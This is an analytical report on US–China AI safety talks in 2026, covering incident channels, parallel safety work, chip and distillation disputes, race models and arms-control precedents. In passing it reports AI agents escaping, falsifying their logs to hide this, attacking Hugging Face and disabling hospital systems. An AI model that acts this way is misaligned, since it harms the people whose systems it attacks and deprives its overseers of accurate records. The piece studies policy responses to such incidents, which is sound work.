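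$$\frac{\alpha q}{\alpha q+\beta(1-q)}.$$

If $q$ is 50 per cent, $\alpha$ is 80 per cent and $\beta$ is 20 per cent, a notice raises the chance that the incident was an accident to 80 per cent. Without a notice, the chance falls to 20 per cent, because the Americans would probably have sent one after a real accident. If the company never learns that its agent has escaped, perhaps because the agent falsified its logs as OpenAI's agents did in July, the Americans would send no notice, and Beijing could be more convinced of an attack than if the channel had never existed. This is the best argument for having strict domestic reporting rules before anyone relies on the channel.

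A notice is more believable if it includes the remedy. A spy agency that had disabled a hospital on purpose would defeat its own purpose by sending the key, so $\beta$ is much lower for a notice with the key than for an apology alone.

In the reverse case, a Chinese agent is found in an American hospital. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. American officials with that view might initially put the chance of an accident at only 20 per cent, and the same notice would raise it to just 50. If the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model that a criminal had downloaded in a third country, there might be no notice. The developer has no logs of what people do with its model on their own computers, so the Chinese desk could truthfully answer only that it didn't know.

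### Safety in parallel

An incident channel deals with accidents after they begin. To prevent them, each country has to change how its own companies build and test AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that neither country needs a deal with the other to do so. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes the most important decisions domestically and reduces the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does.

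Talks between the two governments would then help each side get better at safety, mainly by exchanging warnings about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. They would also let each side see roughly what the other was doing. Sheehan thinks officials who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it is taking none, which makes them more willing to cut corners themselves.

Sheehan accepts that a method for testing a dangerous ability can be close to a method for creating it. His rule of thumb is that a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because developers have no standard way to calculate either number for a new technique. If technical exchanges seem too risky, he would discuss general approaches to testing instead.

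Sheehan expects both countries to learn from each other. Technical research on frontier safety is older and deeper in the United States, but China has spent four years building a system in which developers must register and test their models. Sheehan thinks China did this without slowing innovation much. He doesn't want Americans to copy the system's censorship, but he thinks other parts of it are worth studying. He also says later breakthroughs in safety may well come from China.

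If Chinese officials claim to take a danger seriously, American officials can ask detailed questions and soon find out whether anyone has thought about it, without having to believe Chinese promises. Sheehan calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. That is worth having, although an official can understand a danger and still decide to accept the risk. The officials at the talks may also know much less than the engineers at the companies.

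### What parallel work leaves out

Suppose a precaution brings a country a benefit $b$, brings its rival a benefit $s$, and costs $c$, including any time lost in the race. The country will take the precaution by itself if $b\ge c$. If both countries take it, each ends up with $b+s-c$. Parallel work therefore misses every precaution for which

$$b<c<b+s.$$

With $b=3$, $s=2$ and $c=4$, a country that takes the precaution alone loses 1, but if both take it, each gains 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the countries need a binding deal to escape it. A long delay before releasing a powerful model is probably a precaution of this kind, because it also protects people in other countries, while the country that delays bears the whole burden.

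Talks can still help by lowering the cost of testing. If the two sides share a cheaper way to run a test and the cost falls to 2.5, each will run it without being asked. The cost may also fall when a government learns that its rival is testing too, since much of the cost is the fear of being overtaken. Sheehan concedes that his approach may be insufficient. He treats binding agreements as a bonus, but some precautions require them and wouldn't happen even if parallel work went perfectly.

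### Rules for the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts from the main agencies hold such talks regularly and exchange what they know about a short list of dangers, including hacking, help with weapons, and unreliable AI that damages critical infrastructure. They quote two AI researchers, Christina Knight and Scott Singer, who want the talks to produce "a shared understanding of risk" and best practices for reducing it.

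The main rule is that neither side would adopt a test or safeguard in return for a concession. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict its open models would all stay off the agenda, though the two sides could discuss how to make open models more secure. Sheehan also opposes trading safety work for chips. He thinks a government that does safety work only to get better chips will do it badly, and that the Americans should walk away if chips are all Chinese officials want. MacCarthy and Schonander apply the rule to Washington too, warning it not to use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

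Some advocates of pursuing incident channels and safety work in parallel cite the 2024 promise by the United States and China to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as a model. In their view, each government had already decided on the policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has argued for agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. Triolo wanted a crisis mechanism with red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought that this, too, was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. They thought that, at most, each side might promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened. By September the two governments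 had agreed on an incident channel, so part of Triolo's idea was more realistic than MacCarthy and Schonander expected, although the red lines still don't exist.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

At their meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. They also agreed to resume the high-level military contacts that China had cut off after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

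The AI talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander blame their failure on a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade, and no second round followed while Biden was president. But an existing disagreement may explain whom China sent. Its main complaint about AI at the time was the American restrictions on chips, and diplomats were the natural people to make it. Sending more engineers wouldn't have removed that disagreement.

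Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, led it. This arrangement is attractive because the two men meet often and have their leaders' confidence. But it puts AI safety in the same talks as tariffs, which MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to avoid.

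Trump and Xi endorsed the results in Washington a few days later. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the talks should cover next, summarizes the terms for Chinese readers. Its summary closely matches the White House's version but uses a different name for the technology.

| | White House, as Berkowitz quotes it | Caixin's summary, translated |
|---|---|---|
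| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| The channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Channel for communicating about AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Three days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still calling it AI. When asked whether the talks were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, he said that the United Nations should be the main channel and described the talks with Washington as part of a constructive relationship between the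 two countries, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The difference in names is harmless in itself, but the incident desks would have a real problem if one side took "SI" to mean only the most advanced systems and the other took "AI" to include any chatbot.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for the November round was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve, given their relationship.

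Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said both sides had confirmed that the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Abiri's article, published on 24 November, also described it as upcoming. There has been no public confirmation that the dialogue took place.

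There is no public sign yet that the channel works. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled these points privately. If they haven't, an American official who learned that an AI agent had shut down a hospital in Chengdu would first have to work out whom to call.

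## How the race and the cooperation affect each other

Many of the same officials manage both the competition and the cooperation. Bessent leads the American side of the AI safety talks, and in July 2026 he threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions. A quarrel about the race can therefore easily stop the cooperation, and what officials learn from each other in the talks can change how hard their countries race.

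### Issue linkage

Issue linkage means making progress on one subject depend on another. It can make a deal possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule on testing AI models benefits the United States by 3 points and harms China by 2, while licences for better chips benefit China by 4 and harm the United States by 2. Neither side would make its concession without something in return, but if they trade, the United States gains 1 and China gains 2. The drawback is that if Congress later cancels the licences, China no longer has a reason to keep the testing rule.

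A government can also hold existing cooperation hostage. Let $a$ be what it loses by suspending talks, $p$ the chance that the suspension wins a concession, $G$ the value of that concession, and $d$ the value of being seen to respond. It will suspend the talks if

$$pG+d>a.$$

The more one side seems to need the talks, the more likely its rival is to expect a concession. So people who want an AI incident channel have to persuade their own government that the channel is vital without encouraging the rival to threaten to close it as leverage.

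China suspended several kinds of cooperation with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August it cancelled three sets of military talks, including regular meetings on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had warned of something like this in 2021, when he told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

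Climate change and drug smuggling harm both China and the United States, but that shared interest didn't protect their talks on either problem. China lost little by going a few months without those talks, since it could go on building solar panels and arresting smugglers by itself. The military talks probably mattered more to the Americans, whose ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast, than to China. Chinese officers have often argued that safety rules would only encourage bolder patrols. China therefore cut off talks about accidents while its forces were holding large exercises around Taiwan, when an accident was unusually likely.

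Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but the two presidents didn't agree to restore the military talks until a year later. Unofficial meetings of experts, known as Track Two, helped bring about that agreement. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the Americans used such meetings to suggest who should talk and about what, then negotiated the details officially. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, says years of similar meetings made the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons possible. Track Two can preserve ideas and personal contacts when official talks stop, but its participants can't notify Beijing on the government's behalf that an AI agent has escaped.

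### Chips

At the AI talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to lifting American limits on chip sales, according to former Biden administration officials. But US trade representative Jamieson Greer attended the AI talks in New York in September 2026 and said that nobody had raised export controls there, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). He also said that the American side had taken all controls related to national security "off the table" in that week's trade talks. China's list of eight results from the Xi-Trump summit didn't mention the controls either.

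Kyle Chan found this strange, because Xi had regularly complained about chips to Biden. He thinks China has grown more confident that it can make its own. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market this year, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 per cent. When Trump and Nvidia tried to get the H200 chip back into China, Beijing resisted at first, then let a few companies buy limited quantities. The Korea Times reports that the delay contributed to a $400 million charge for Nvidia's unsold stock.

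This weakens linkage in both directions. Washington can't gain much by offering a chip that Beijing is rationing, and Beijing has less reason to make the safety talks conditional on getting it. New restrictions may have a different effect. Paul Triolo says Chinese officials would see new controls as a breach of the October 2025 trade truce between the two countries, and would retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need.

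The restrictions of 16 November tested this. They require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies based in the United States. They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter controls, had argued that even an escalation wouldn't "preclude" cooperation on AI safety, as MacCarthy and Schonander report. Events so far support him, although China had threatened countermeasures and may still take them.

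### Copying by distillation

The two governments have openly argued about distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had a second OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to train a model made by Alibaba. A developer can collect such answers once and reuse them without paying the American company again. The smaller model acquires some, but not all, of the larger one's skills.

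On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from the models since at least late 2024. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, and promised to retaliate if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

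Distillation may not legally be theft. Some legal specialists doubt that a model's answers count as intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, though a company that uses fake accounts to collect those answers breaks the terms of service. It is also unclear how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one of several reasons.

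Unlike chips, distillation was on the agenda at an official meeting, though a separate one from the AI session in New York. US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the Reuters investigation. The Chinese said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda when Xi came to Washington. Neither government has said publicly whether distillation came up in the New York session, so we don't know whether they kept it out, as Greer says they did with export controls.

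The dispute didn't stop that session, which took place 12 days after the American accusation, but it could still damage the cooperation in less visible ways. A Chinese researcher who wants to know whether an American model will help with a cyberattack may send it thousands of questions, which looks a lot like distillation to the company. If American companies block all such traffic, they also block some outside safety testing. And a Chinese company that fears American sanctions has less reason to tell its own government about an accident if the details may reach Washington.

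### Access to American models

In June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and those restrictions could also have come up in the safety talks. Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, describes Chinese access to American models as "politically radioactive", and there is no public record of either government raising it in the talks.

The June order probably put less pressure on the talks than the chip controls or the distillation charges did. It applied to America's allies as well as to China, so it was hard to present as an attack on China alone. It also took away little that Chinese companies were entitled to, since Anthropic's terms already barred them from using its models, according to Hindustan Times. But its effect could grow if an American model becomes the best tool for finding flaws in hospital software and Chinese hospitals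 can't use it. American warnings about shared dangers may then sound less sincere in Beijing.

### When talks survive

The AI talks survived all three disputes in 2026, which suggests that limiting the agenda helps. The two governments have taken a similar approach to trade by setting up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive" goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* explains that this seems to exclude the hardest subjects, including chips, AI and Taiwan. A dispute about chips therefore need not stop a deal on soybeans.

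But insulating the dialogue from other disputes was easy in 2026, because both presidents wanted their summits to go well and had a trade truce to protect. None of the disputes was as serious for China as Taiwan, which had caused the break in 2022. Taiwan is also becoming more tied to the rest of the relationship. Trump has called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September the White House was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to Heritage Foundation (2026). If he approves it, China may look for something to suspend, and it would lose very little by suspending a new dialogue that has yet to prevent any harm.

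The trade truce could be another test. It runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the AI talks, so a breakdown in trade would also leave the AI talks without their leaders.

Talks are best protected from the rivalry when leaving them would immediately hurt the government that left, as with the search-and-rescue satellites that outlasted the space agreement behind Apollo–Soyuz. An incident channel could gain the same protection if it regularly gave each side useful warnings. General discussions of risk are easier to give up. The two governments could therefore agree in advance that engineers at the incident desks will keep answering each other even if ministers stop meeting. Either government could break that promise, but only by refusing a specific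 warning, which is harder to justify than postponing a meeting.

### What contact tells a rival

Cooperation also affects the race, and may postpone a hostile step. According to Head Topics, American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and he said before the Shenzhen summit that you wouldn't want to "insult China just before you get there". The effect was limited, since the November restrictions came out that same week. The summit also covered trade and many other subjects, so the AI talks can explain little of any delay.

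Contact can also leak technical knowledge, or reassure each side that the other is taking precautions. It can show a rival how close the race is, and even an offer to talk may do this. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Someone in Beijing who believed this might decide it was a good time to speed up.

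After the New York talks, Bessent called for "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Game theory suggests that such transparency can make the race more dangerous as well as safer.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how this can happen with a simple model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI:

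1. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$.
2. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is $c-s$.
3. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's own safety level.
4. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams.

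The larger $\mu$ is, the more skill matters. The stronger team usually wins when $\mu$ is large, even if it is careful, but a weaker team can easily overtake it by skipping precautions when $\mu$ is small.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. With two teams, the winner's safety level is as follows (any result above 1 means complete safety):

- If neither team knows any team's capability, even its own, it is $\mu/(2e)$.
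- If each team knows only its own capability, it is $c/(1+e)$.
- If both teams know both capabilities, it is $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's lead in capability.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill ($\mu$) | Enmity ($e$) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
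| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

(When the last column has more than one stable outcome, the figure is for the safest.)

Disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing about how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners on safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Stronger teams then have to give up some safety to stay ahead of it. Extra teams also make the race more dangerous, which matters for AI because several companies are racing on each side. In the first row of the table, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent with five teams that know nothing and zero with two.

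Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table clearly supports this for a team's knowledge of its own capabilities. But the United States and China already have a fairly good idea of how capable their own models are, so talks would mostly move them from the fourth column towards the fifth. That increases the danger in the first two rows, makes no difference in the third and reduces it in the last.

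The model's percentages are useful only for comparing one situation with another, because they depend on simplifying assumptions. Each team chooses once and can't respond to what the other does. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Skipping precautions always speeds a team up, although in practice an AI company whose agents keep breaking into other people's systems may lose time to investigations and repairs.

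### Close rivals and distant ones

Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger, depending on how close the rival is. In the first row of the table, a team that knows its own capability is 1.5 but knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.75, which means a 25 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. If it then learns that the rival's capability is 1.4, its lead is only 0.1, so it cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. If it had instead learned that the rival's capability was 0.5, its lead of 1 would have allowed complete safety.

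Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same two opposing effects in their model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. Learning that a rival is close should alarm states most in the races that Emery-Xu and colleagues consider most dangerous, where a small lead can decide the winner.

Bessent estimates that the United States leads by three to six months, which puts the two countries fairly close together. VOA reports that McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments already think the race is close, more accurate information may not change much. That information would do the most harm if American officials believed they had a comfortable lead and then learned in a safety meeting that an unreleased Chinese model was nearly as capable as theirs.

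A large gap isn't always safe either, because the side behind may take a risk to close it. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said so in a speech. The news reassured Washington, but it also exposed Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles as false, and some historians think this helped to persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the following year. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also found that trailing players took more risks, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

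### What to reveal

Transparency helps more when rivals already have some understanding that they will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms can keep to a safe pace more easily if neither can hide new models for long. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed. A firm that cheats for six months before its rival notices gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If the rival notices after one month, the lead is worth only about two weeks. But racing remains a stable outcome for both firms however short the delay is, so transparency won't necessarily get them to reach an understanding in the first place.

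Washington and Beijing have no such understanding about capabilities. For now, they have little to gain by telling each other how strong their unreleased models are, and learning that the models are about equally strong could make both less careful. If they later agree to delay dangerous models, each will need this information to check that the other is complying.

Information about precautions is safer to share than information about capabilities. China can describe which tests its companies run and who can stop a release, without giving any model's score.

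Incident warnings are harder to separate from information about capabilities. A country that warns a rival that an AI agent broke into a hospital through a previously unknown flaw also reveals that it has a model able to find such flaws. The rival still needs the warning, and it will probably learn about the flaw anyway when its engineers examine the hospital's computers.

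## A first step towards restraint or a cover for racing

Narrow cooperation doesn't slow the AI race now, but it may affect the chance that the United States and China agree to slow it later. According to the first-step thesis, small deals build the contacts, shared ideas and verification methods that rivals need before they can agree on limits. The cover thesis is that such deals calm the public and let leaders keep racing, perhaps even faster.

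The race would continue at first whether a small deal was a first step or a cover, so its continuing is little evidence for either thesis. Suppose the rivals' chance of agreeing on a binding limit each year is $h$ without a small deal and $h'$ with one. The first-step thesis is that $h'$ is larger than $h$, and the cover thesis is that it is smaller. The average wait for a limit is $1/h$ years without the deal and $1/h'$ years with it. If $h$ is 5 per cent, the wait without a deal is 20 years. A deal that doubles the chance shortens the wait to 10 years, and one that halves it lengthens the wait to 40.

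Nobody can observe these chances directly, but if either thesis is right, there should be evidence of it. If small deals are first steps, later agreements should reuse their people, ideas or equipment. If they are cover for racing, rivals should shift their competition to whatever the deal doesn't restrict, while public pressure fades and leaders win support for the deal by promising more weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that successful arms agreements have often served several purposes at once, so motives won't settle the question. Even if a president signs a deal to quiet his critics, engineers may still build something useful on it.

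### The test ban

By the early 1960s, nuclear tests in the open air had spread fallout around the world, and parents worried about it getting into milk. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all tests but couldn't agree on inspections, which were needed because an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake from a distance. The Americans wanted to visit at least seven suspicious sites a year, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three.

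In August 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty instead. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. President Kennedy presented it to Americans as a first step. Both superpowers then moved their testing underground.

| Nuclear tests | 1953–62 | 1964–73 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 268 | 389 |
| Soviet Union | 218 | 174 |
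| Total | 486 | 563 |

American testing, excluding tests held jointly with Britain, rose by 45 per cent, while Soviet testing fell by a fifth. The earlier decade is an awkward comparison because it includes both a pause of almost three years and a rush of 175 tests in 1962. But the treaty clearly didn't stop either country from developing new weapons. Kennedy had won over his military chiefs partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the protest movement lost much of its support once the fallout stopped. This fits the view that the treaty was a cover for racing, although ending the fallout was worthwhile in itself.

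Later history fits the first-step thesis better. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States delayed ratifying it, partly because some officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Hard rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves unusually well, so estimates based on the rock in Nevada made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were.

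The two countries tackled this problem in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists brought instruments to a test in Nevada that August, and Americans did the same at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan a month later. One method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it did so showed how powerful the explosion was. The scientists compared the result with readings from earthquake detectors. The governments then agreed on rules for checking the 1974 limit, and those rules took effect in 1990. Some of the weapons scientists who met at the test sites worked together again after the Soviet collapse.

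This is good evidence that rivals can work together to build a verification method and then rely on it. However, the experiment came 25 years after the first treaty, when Mikhail Gorbachev had already changed Soviet policy, so Gray could have said that agreement came once it mattered less. Negotiators had sought a ban on all tests in 1963, but it wasn't ready to sign until 1996 and still hadn't entered into force thirty years later.

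*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests the Joint Verification Experiment as a model for checking AI commitments, probably by tracking computing power. In an AI version, each country might run a training job of known size in one of its data centres while meters from both countries recorded it. Engineers would then compare the readings. The two governments could do this before agreeing on any limit, but they would have less reason to than the superpowers did in 1988, when there was already a limit that both wanted to check.

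### Multiple warheads

The 1972 SALT I agreements are a clearer case of a race shifting to something a deal didn't limit. One of them froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, but it didn't limit warheads. American engineers had already learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. By the mid-1970s, 550 American silos held missiles with three warheads each, 1,650 in total. The Soviets followed, and over the 1970s the number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet number roughly tripled.

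The race to put more warheads on each missile was under way before SALT I was signed in 1972. The United States had deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles in 1970. Each government had offered to ban them on terms the other was sure to refuse. The Americans demanded inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviets, who were behind, wanted to keep the right to test. But once SALT I froze the number of launchers, adding warheads was an obvious way to get ahead. Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, also tied his support for the agreement to money for a new bomber and a new missile submarine. The extra warheads made a surprise attack more tempting, since one missile could now destroy several in their silos. Reducing that temptation had been Schelling's main reason for wanting arms control.

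The other main agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the treaty to a community of American experts. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations depended heavily on these experts' theories and models. The American government adopted their ideas as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. In 1967 Kosygin, the Soviet premier, angrily rejected the American argument that missile defences fuelled the arms race, because he thought defence was moral and attack was not, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

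The Soviets also had a simpler reason to sign. A treaty would stop the American missile defence that Congress had funded, which was likely to be better than theirs. The experts may mainly have shown Moscow how to serve an interest it already had. In Adler's account, the ideas came before the treaty, so the case is better evidence for bringing experts together than for signing small deals. Even expert networks have limits. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines how they supported American and Russian nuclear programmes in the 1990s, many of which eventually faltered.

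SALT I did include two useful measures that later treaties built on. The two governments promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other, and they set up a commission to deal with complaints about compliance. In 1991 the superpowers signed a treaty that limited long-range warheads as well as launchers, but by then each had spent two decades building more warheads.

### The 1973 agreement

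The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War is hard to fit to either thesis because it did so little. Soviet leaders proposed that the superpowers renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought this was a trap, since NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a larger Soviet army. Over a year of negotiation, he turned the proposal into a general promise of restraint and of urgent consultation whenever nuclear war seemed possible. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Washington in June 1973.

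Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that October. Moscow had learned of the plan a few days earlier and flown out its advisers' families, but it gave Washington no clear warning. Later that month Brezhnev threatened to send troops, and the United States put its forces around the world on higher alert without consulting him. The two governments talked throughout the crisis, but they would surely have done so without the agreement. Kissinger later doubted that it had been worth the effort.

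The 1973 text set no limits, created no office and gave engineers nothing to build or measure, so later negotiators had little to reuse. There is also little sign that it made the public complacent, since people were worried about a war and an oil crisis. Some of the AI commitments could have just as little effect. A general statement that people should control AI resembles the 1973 text, whereas an incident channel with its own staff would be closer to the SALT commission.

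### Who expects what from AI talks

Brundage and Werner are among the advocates of gradual engagement. They expect China to build very powerful AI eventually, because American chip controls slow it down but can't stop it. They would have the United States keep competing while reassuring Chinese leaders that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine their rule. A government that feared for its survival might cut corners on safety, or even go to war. They wanted to start soon, before Beijing put its full industrial strength behind AI, and to work towards commitments that each side could verify.

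People who want AI development to stop have more reason to fear that the talks will serve as a cover for racing. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to VOA, she wrote that "it can't wait until 2027". She wasn't criticising the talks with China, but a colleague who didn't want to vote for a pause could point to them and claim that the president already had the danger under control.

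*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes a related complaint about AI companies. Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while hoping for what it calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy its safety practices. If even the best company's practices are "woefully inadequate", as the essay claims, then copying them does little to make up for a faster race. The same could be true of two governments that exchange best practices.

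Hawks worry instead that agreements would slow the United States and leave China free. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) made this case in July in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They think China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and officials will make American companies obey. They also think China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

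They also think China gains standing. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they see as a way for China to pose as the author of the world's AI rules. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. They compare such schemes to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. They would instead deny China advanced chips and other inputs, and build AI as quickly as possible.

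Their article was aimed at treaties and global rules, and it came out before the two governments agreed on their dialogue. Their objections about cheating and delay matter much less for narrow cooperation, which sets no limits. Their argument about standing does apply, since regular talks with Washington help China present itself as an equal in AI. But if talks lead to limits, as advocates of gradual engagement hope, the objections about cheating and delay would apply too. Hawks who oppose even modest talks may therefore accept the first-step thesis but object to the limits that talks could lead to.

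### A call to slow down

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had become more worried because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He warned that within six to twelve months, stronger agents behaving in the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

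He didn't call for a halt. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without such checks. Some of this would need government support, because it may not be legal for competitors to do it alone.
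3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment research. But he insisted that China must not overtake the United States and wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk said they agreed with him about slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions that ranged from dismissing the essay as marketing before Anthropic's public share offering to thinking that pacing was "nowhere near enough".

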